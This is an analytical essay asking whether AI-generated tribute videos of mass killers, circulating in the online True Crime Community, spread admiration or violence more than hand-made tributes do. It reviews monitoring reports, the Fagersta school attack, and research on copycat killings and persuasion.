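The Christchurch gunman's livestream shows how far material about an attack could spread without generative AI. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* recounts that Facebook removed the stream after it ended, but by then users had copied it across Facebook and to YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Facebook's detection software failed to stop the copies even though the company knew exactly which video to look for.

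The livestream is an imperfect baseline because not every copy was a tribute. Some people shared it out of horror or curiosity. The number of copies a platform removes also doesn't measure the audience, since software can block a copy before anyone watches it. But people did use the footage to make tributes. ISD's *It is still shockingly easy to find terrorist content on TikTok* (2023) cites a three-month study from 2021 that found 30 TikTok videos supporting the gunman. Thirteen contained material he had created, and three used footage from video games designed to re-create the attack.

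Some of these hand-made videos had audiences similar to those Graphika reports for AI ones. In March 2023, a Spectrum News reporter quickly searched TikTok and found a two-day-old video glorifying the gunman that already had over 1,000 views. One video can't represent all the others, but hand-made tributes could clearly get "thousands of views" before lifelike AI video existed.

Copying alone can also multiply an audience. In January 2024, an American man accused of beheading his father posted a video of the severed head on YouTube, where it got roughly 5,000 views in over five hours. Richards, in *TikTok is failing to contain violent beheading content on its platform*, found that copies and related deepfakes had since drawn millions of views on TikTok. Her total combines the two, so it's unclear whether AI added many views to those the copies would have drawn anyway. The deepfakes also weren't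 necessarily tributes to the killer, though they publicised the killing.

Music is no easier to compare, because the songs whose play counts Pieslak and FDD reported have different subjects and audiences.

People have kept making tributes by hand since AI video arrived. GPAHE's *The Virtual Recreation of Extremist Violence on TikTok* (2026), published on 21 October, describes videos made with BONELAB, a virtual-reality game. Players re-create white supremacist attacks with matching weapons, locations and neo-Nazi symbols, and some simulate attacks on schools or LGBTQ+ people. The videos circulate in TikTok's TCC, alongside the edits and AI clips that GPAHE described in March.

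Eight days later, GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026) announced that TikTok had taken down 37 videos and seven TCC accounts. GPAHE had made further complaints together with the Greek Helsinki Monitor, a human-rights group, and its co-founder. The videos included BONELAB re-creations and other content glorifying killers.

These removals show that hand-made tributes can stay on TikTok until outsiders complain, even when they include weapons and Nazi symbols, which ought to be easier to recognise than a dancing man. They also suggest that AI hasn't fully replaced older methods. Some fans still put effort into re-creating an attack in a game, perhaps because they enjoy building and playing it, which they can't do with a generated clip. The removals don't show how many people had watched the videos.

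### A fairer comparison

A better way to measure AI's effect on popularity would be to compare AI and hand-made tributes from the same accounts, since they would share a maker and most of their followers. The monitors who describe AI tributes have not done this. Sibley and Bowes's *Exploiting the Algorithm* comes closest. It counted AI-generated and total posts on X by seven British extreme-right groups and activists up to 9 May 2025, starting in January where possible. It found that 62 of 4,664 posts involved AI, or about 1.3%, and no account exceeded roughly 2%.

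Sibley and Bowes did not compare engagement, and their sample would make that difficult. Four of the seven accounts had between four and seven AI posts each, and one had none. Most AI content carried no label, so some classifications are uncertain. AI posting also spiked twice, once when the anti-Muslim group Britain First was promoting a rally. If its AI posts had drawn more views that week, the reason might have been interest in the rally. The accounts mostly posted about migration and politics, so the results wouldn't show how fans of killers respond.

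A study of tributes could use the same basic design with more suitable accounts. Researchers would choose a few hundred accounts that post both AI and hand-made tributes, without first looking at which posts were popular. They would check each account every few hours and save every new tribute, so that the sample included videos that TikTok removed the next day. Analysts who couldn't see the view counts would then label each tribute as made with AI, made without it, or unclear.

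The researchers would record views after a day, a week and a month, along with the time of any removal. Within each account, they would compare AI and hand-made tributes to the same attacker from about the same week, using the median so that one viral video didn't decide the result. This would show whether AI tributes last longer and draw more views. The researchers could use matching software like the tool in the SPLC study to include copies on other platforms. They would need to be careful when matching sound, because unrelated videos can use the same song. The Christchurch recording caused a problem for SPLC because the gunman had played music during much of the attack.

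Even this study would leave out people who started making tributes because of AI, since it would include only accounts that also post hand-made ones. It also couldn't show whether AI tributes take viewers away from other tributes. To find that out, researchers would need to see how total views of all tributes change when AI tools become harder to use.

Sora's closure in April 2026 provided one chance to test whether AI tributes reach new viewers. If they had been doing so, accounts that relied on Sora should have lost more views after the closure than similar accounts that made edits by hand. If the Sora accounts went back to hand-made edits and kept the same audience, AI had mostly been replacing other tributes. The test would be weak if most of these accounts had switched to another AI tool within days, and outsiders who started now would miss any posts that platforms have since removed.

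TikTok could measure this much better with its own records. It knows roughly how many separate accounts watched each video and whether they had watched tributes before. If most viewers of a video of a killer dancing had never watched a tribute, the video probably brought tributes to a wider audience. If nearly all of them already followed several fan accounts, it mostly gave existing fans more to watch.

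## Does AI deepen veneration or make violence more likely?

Some fans say AI videos make them feel closer to the killers they admire. Monitors have not tested whether the videos win new fans or lead to attacks, so those effects are much less clear. A Swedish teenager who reportedly made such videos attacked his school in August 2026, but the case doesn't show what part making them played in his decision.

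### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports on AI tributes often move from admiration to violence within a sentence or two. Graphika writes that the videos normalise violent acts and may encourage people to commit them. Lucini accepts that dancing killers don't explicitly incite murder, but says the videos make violence seem normal. Neither study measured an effect on viewers. Such statements combine three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

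| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Existing fans become more attached to a killer | Fans' feelings before and after they take up AI tributes, compared with those of fans who keep to hand-made ones |
| People who were not fans become fans | Platform records showing that people first met the fandom through an AI tribute and then came back for more |
| Attacks become more likely | More attacks or serious plots among people who see many AI tributes than among similar people who see few |

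The claim about attacks is the hardest to test because attacks are rare. Suppose researchers could follow 5,000 fans who watch AI tributes and 5,000 who don't, and that one fan in 2,000 normally attacks somebody each year. If the tributes had no effect, each group would average 2.5 attacks a year. If they doubled the risk, the first group would average five. But even without any effect, a group that size would have five or more attacks in about one year out of nine. Researchers would probably have to study warning signs instead, such as fans writing about planning an attack, and many of those fans would never carry one out.

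### Why a killer might feel more real

The best evidence on attachment comes from the fans. Graphika reports that TCC members who enjoy videos of killers in everyday situations say the videos make the killers "real" and help viewers feel closer to them. Some of these fans were small children or not yet born at the time of the attacks. A 16-year-old in 2026 was born about eleven years after the Columbine shooting and was a toddler when the Sandy Hook shooting happened. She knows the attackers from old photographs, and a video of one laughing or playing with a cat makes him look like someone she could meet.

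But people who leave comments like these have usually enjoyed the video, and those who thought it looked fake may have scrolled past without commenting. A fan may also have felt just as close to the same killer earlier, from reading his diary. ISD's *Memetic violence* (2025) found that fans often prize journals, family photographs and details of an attacker's clothes at least as much as attack footage or manifestos. Fans therefore had ways to make a killer feel like a real person long before AI, and the comments don't show that AI videos do it better.

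Videos made on request are a different kind of evidence, because they show fans taking part. Striking edits already earned their makers status in the TCC, and AI tools could let a lonely teenager who can't draw or edit earn it too. She might then find it harder to leave, because she would lose her friends and her audience. In *Algorithmic extremism with AI-powered radicalization tools*, David Riedman, who runs a database of American school shootings, calls new image generators very bad news for online radicalisation. He bases this on his own trial of one tool and examples from social media, and gives no data on how users changed.

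Ondrak, writing for GNET, offers a theory of how taking part could lead to violence. Folklorists use the word "ostension" for when people stop telling a story and start acting it out. Ondrak compares this to the Slender Man stabbing of 2014, in which two American girls attacked a classmate to please a monster invented on an internet forum. The idea fits the TCC, whose members share stories about killers and sometimes add to them by attacking someone. The theory is a reason to worry about tributes in general, but it applies to pencil drawings as much as to AI videos, so it gives no reason to think that AI tributes are worse.

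Death tolls are a more specific concern. Viewers who see a death toll beside each dancing killer learn how the fandom ranks killers. Someone already planning an attack could conclude that killing one or two people would earn him ridicule. Terrorgram's followers ranked killers this way before AI video existed, so AI has at most spread the rankings to viewers who would never have found them on Telegram.

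### Effort, jokes and attention

AI could also weaken veneration by reducing the effort that goes into a tribute. A fan who rebuilds a school room by room inside a game spends many hours thinking about the attack, while one who uploads a photograph to a dance app may soon forget the result. Effort can create attachment. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) found that people would pay more for a storage box they had assembled than for an identical one that came ready-made. If the same holds for tributes, makers who switch to AI may feel less attached to each video and to the killer in it. Pieslak's argument about authenticity suggests the same, though it concerned music.

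This argument is stronger for single videos than for the people who make them. Making one video of a dancing killer in thirty seconds shows little devotion, but a person who makes them every week and takes requests may be as committed as someone who paints tributes by hand.

Much of the content is also ironic, or made to get a reaction. Some of the users Graphika found belong to the self-described True Cringe Community, which claims to mock the True Crime Community (TCC). Graphika says they still glorify killers and readily excuse and promote violence. Argentino's *Examining the Soyjak Attacker Video Fandom (Part I)* describes another network that mixes trolling with elements of the TCC and Terrorgram. Its members make edits and fan art, role-play, and dress up as attackers.

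Irony is good evidence that not every admiring video expresses love for a killer, but it is weaker evidence that the people who make the videos are harmless. Someone can post jokes for months and come to mean them, or mean them from the start and use humor as cover. Others in the community may not know which, and a person planning an attack could take their own jokes as encouragement.

### Do the videos bring in new fans?

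Lucini saw comments that pointed curious viewers to information about an attacker. These comments suggest how a tribute could lead to recruitment, but they don't show how viewers reacted to the information, which may have disgusted them.

After the Fagersta attack, the Swedish journalist Åsa Erlandsson said in *Konto hyllade skolmördare* (Theander Olsson, 2026) that many people who watch this material don't really think about where they have ended up online. That could make them easier to draw in, because they aren't on their guard. It could equally mean that the videos have little effect on them.

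In interviews, people who know the community put more weight on platforms' recommendations. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cum ajung criminalii modele de admirație pe internet*, which summarises a CBS News report, ISD's Katherine Keneally said children usually arrive after searching for a topic such as school shootings, which leads the platform to recommend similar content. A former member remembered TikTok videos telling viewers they could be the next big name. Neither account depends on AI, and a child who makes the same search could just as easily find a hand-made edit.

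New fans also leave the community. Herberhold told CBS that she had helped 18 children leave it, and that most young people grow out of their interest in violence. A rise in newcomers would therefore matter less if most lost interest within a few months, though some could still come to harm in that time.

### Attackers from the True Crime Community

There is much stronger evidence that the TCC matters than that AI does. In an October 2025 study, ISD linked at least 15 school shootings or disrupted plots since the start of 2024 to the community. The attacks in the United States killed 11 people and injured 45. By April 2026, ISD had counted at least nine attacks and 16 disrupted plots.

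ISD describes the attacks as "memetic". The attacker refers to an earlier killing that fans admire, changes some details to make it his own, and tries to draw attention to his version. The community guarantees him an audience that will study everything he leaves behind. The first of a recent series of attackers became a celebrity partly because she had been active in the community, so fans already knew her and had many of her posts to examine. A later attacker wrote her name on his rifle.

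The study's analysts usually connected an attacker to the TCC through material that person had shared or created about earlier killers. This shows that many attackers were fans, but not that being a fan made them attack. A teenager who already wanted to kill people might seek out others who admired killers. ISD also found members who beg one another not to attack, some for moral reasons and some because they fear bans and police attention.

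The most direct testimony that the community can cause an attack comes from a former member whom CBS called Vesper. He planned an attack on his school in Australia in 2023, but a friend he had confided in warned the school. Știrile ProTV reports that he believes that without the TCC he would probably have killed himself and would never have come up with the plan. He may be misjudging his past motives, but he is describing his own experience, and the claim does not flatter him. He made the plan before Viggle launched, so dancing videos made with that tool cannot have influenced it.

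ISD's study does not report that AI-made content played a part in any of the attacks, and the timing of the attacks doesn't suggest a simple link either. ISD thought attacks had spiked in late 2024, about a year before Graphika watched fans filling TikTok and X with lifelike scenes. In the last months of 2025, while fans were using Sora heavily, ISD recorded one attack and two disrupted plots. As of its update of 6 April 2026, it knew of four disrupted plots and no attacks that year. Several attacks by teenagers followed in the summer, after Sora had closed. GNET's *Posts tagged with ‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’* lists case studies of killings or attacks in the Philippines, Germany, Sweden and Italy between June and September, though some of these attackers may not have belonged to the TCC.

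Such small numbers can't rule out an effect, and the totals can't be compared across organisations. Refresher's *Na sociálnych sieťach rastie nebezpečná komunita mladých ľudí*, which also relays CBS reporting, reports nearly 30 attacks worldwide since 2024. That is about three times ISD's April figure for attacks, but close to its combined figure for attacks and plots. ADL's *True Crime Community (TCC)* counts 56 perpetrators and suspects. It excludes the two attackers of a San Diego mosque in May 2026 because, although they knew the culture, they did not call themselves members.

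### The Fagersta attack

On 21 August 2026, an 18-year-old took a sword into his school in Fagersta, Sweden, killed a 17-year-old girl and injured three others. GNET's *No More Edits* (2026) describes his costume as a tribute to a man who wore nearly the same clothes when he attacked a school in the Swedish town of Trollhättan in 2015. That man chose his victims out of hostility to immigration. The Fagersta suspect apparently admired him but did not share his purpose. GNET says the suspect had spent two years collecting, editing and reposting material about killers, and calls this fandom his "driving ideology".

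Revontulet's *The Fagersta attack and the attacker's online community*, written with a Swedish election-monitoring project, says the suspect was a fairly well-regarded editor in the TCC who posted AI-generated videos of killers dancing, including the Trollhättan attacker. Vísir's *Mynd af sverði birt um hálftíma fyrir morðið*, citing the Swedish broadcaster SVT, reports that the suspect's account had more than 3,700 followers and had posted 17 edits, mostly AI videos of this kind.

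SVT had not conclusively tied the account to the suspect at that point. The day after the attack, a police source told Reuters that investigators were still checking, according to Cyprus Mail's *Swedish police probe online networks after teenage girl killed* (2026). GNET and Revontulet later treated the account as his. If they are right, this is the clearest documented case of someone who made AI tributes and then carried out an attack.

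The case is evidence against the argument that quickly made videos signal weak devotion. The person used a dance template, which takes little effort, but was devoted enough to copy a killer's clothes and kill someone. The case also shows that AI edits can earn status in the community, even though almost anyone can make them.

It doesn't show that making the videos pushed him towards violence. He may have made them because he was already planning to imitate the man in them. The account was a month or two old, though four others with similar names had disappeared since early May, so it is unclear how much of his two years of fandom involved AI. He also had other problems. The Brussels Times' *School attack in Sweden* reports a troubled home, a conviction for an assault at a school, and a foster placement that seemed to help him but he had to leave at 18. He then lived alone with no follow-up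 from local authorities.

He was also in contact with a boy under 18 who was planning a school attack near Stockholm. Police arrested the boy on suspicion of aiding the crime. Encouragement from someone planning his own attack could easily have mattered more than any video. Police were examining whether online communities had "egged on" the suspect, and his messages should be better evidence of his motives than his public posts.

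The community soon began making tributes to him. Vísir describes new videos of him dancing beside a death count of one. Some users congratulated him, and others mocked him for killing only one person. According to Revontulet, he later told interrogators that he had wanted to kill more. The Brussels Times reports that members reused his own material in edits praising him. AI may shorten the time between an attack and its celebration. Anyone considering the next attack could see how quickly a little-known teenager became a character in other people's videos.

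### Research on imitation after mass killings

Criminologists and economists were studying whether mass killings spread long before generative AI existed. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted American data to a model in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. They estimated that the increase lasted 13 days on average, and that each school shooting led to at least 0.22 further ones and each mass killing with firearms to at least 0.30. If the school estimate is right, earlier attacks triggered at least one in five school shootings.

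Lankford and Tomek's *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2018) disputed this and found that the clusters of killings could be due to chance. Random events often bunch together, so three attacks in a fortnight don't prove that one led to another.

The effect of news coverage on mass shootings is just as contested, with credible estimates ranging from almost none to very large. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News Coverage and Mass Shootings in the US*, looked at days when deadly natural disasters abroad pushed shootings out of an American evening news programme. Those disasters shouldn't otherwise affect American gunmen, so any fall in later shootings probably comes from the missing coverage. Jetter and Walker estimated that coverage caused more than half of the mass shootings in their sample. Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, used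 a different statistical model and found that coverage had little short-term effect on how many shootings followed.

The data in these studies end in 2018 or earlier, so AI content played no part in the findings. The studies also look for effects within days or weeks. The Fagersta suspect copied an attack that was almost eleven years old, so a model with a two-week window would not link the two. ISD likewise says that TCC attackers are less likely than traditional copycats to be inspired by recent news coverage. If tributes contribute to violence by keeping old killers popular for years, these methods are badly suited to detecting that effect.

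Studies of what attackers write and wear can find these longer connections. In *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism*, Kupper, Christensen and colleagues (2022) analysed manifestos, livestreams, online announcements and writing on weapons from attacks in five countries, and found links from one attacker's words to another's. Writing about the TCC, Smith and colleagues describe an attacker who tried to re-create a photograph that an earlier attacker had posted, and who wore a shirt recalling one of the Columbine attackers. He was imitating real pictures, and nothing they describe involves AI.

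These studies provide convincing evidence of imitation, but they start with people who attacked. They don't count the readers and viewers who saw the same material and didn't attack, so they can't be used to measure how much it raised anyone's risk.

Attacks can also influence online activity. *The “Tarrant Effect”* examines how far-right shootings in 2018 and 2019 changed the pace of discussion on the forum 8chan and users' engagement with material about the attacks. ISD has noticed that any mass shooting makes TCC forums busier. If a month has many attacks and many AI tributes, it could therefore be only because the attacks prompted fans to make the tributes.

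### What persuasion experiments can and can't tell us

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles from real covert propaganda campaigns with versions written by GPT-3, an early language model, in an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and 44% of those who read the AI versions.

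In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested fake videos of a political scandal. The videos fooled many participants, but text or audio versions of the same false story fooled about as many.

On this evidence, AI content can be about as persuasive as what people make without it, but lifelike video is not especially convincing. This is only indirect evidence about tributes. Both experiments asked adults whether they believed something shortly after a single exposure. A video of a killer dancing contains no claim to believe. It appeals through humour and affection, often to teenagers who choose to watch many such videos and talk about them with friends. Newer generators are also far better than GPT-3. Agreeing with an article is so different from murdering a classmate that the percentages are not useful for judging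 the risk of violence.

To test attachment more closely without showing anyone a real killer, researchers could invent a criminal, randomly assign adult volunteers to see either an AI video or a drawing of him behaving sweetly, and measure their sympathy for him a week later. The results would not settle how a 14-year-old fan reacts, but running the experiment on children that age would be hard to justify.

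### Harm that needs no radicalisation

Tributes can hurt people without changing anyone's views. While Fagersta was still mourning a girl's death, TikTok videos showed it as a number beside a dancing figure, and any of her classmates with an account could have come across them.

People who study this material can be survivors too. Bjørn Ihler, who wrote Revontulet's article, survived the 2011 massacre on the Norwegian island of Utøya. The Fagersta suspect is said to have depicted killers dancing, including the perpetrator of that massacre.

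Some of the clearest statements from victims and relatives concern a work made without AI, *Super Columbine Massacre RPG!*, a 2005 video game in which the player plays as the two attackers. Brian Rohrbough, whose son died at Columbine, said the game disgusted him and trivialised the murderers' actions and the lives of the innocent. Richard Castaldo, whom the attackers shot and paralysed, told the gaming site Kotaku that he appreciated, at least to some degree, that somebody had made it, because it got people talking about Columbine.

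Survivors don't all react alike, and their reactions may depend on a work's purpose. The game's creator meant it as a serious comment on the attack. Castaldo seems less likely to say the same about the cheerful AI re-enactment of Columbine that Graphika found.

AI makes it easier to hurt victims' relatives with scenes that never happened. A hand-drawn tribute usually shows the killer, while a lifelike AI video can show a murdered child alive and smiling at him, or saying that the murder was deserved. A single video can hurt a relative who sees it, even if few tributes involve AI and no viewer becomes a fan of the killer.
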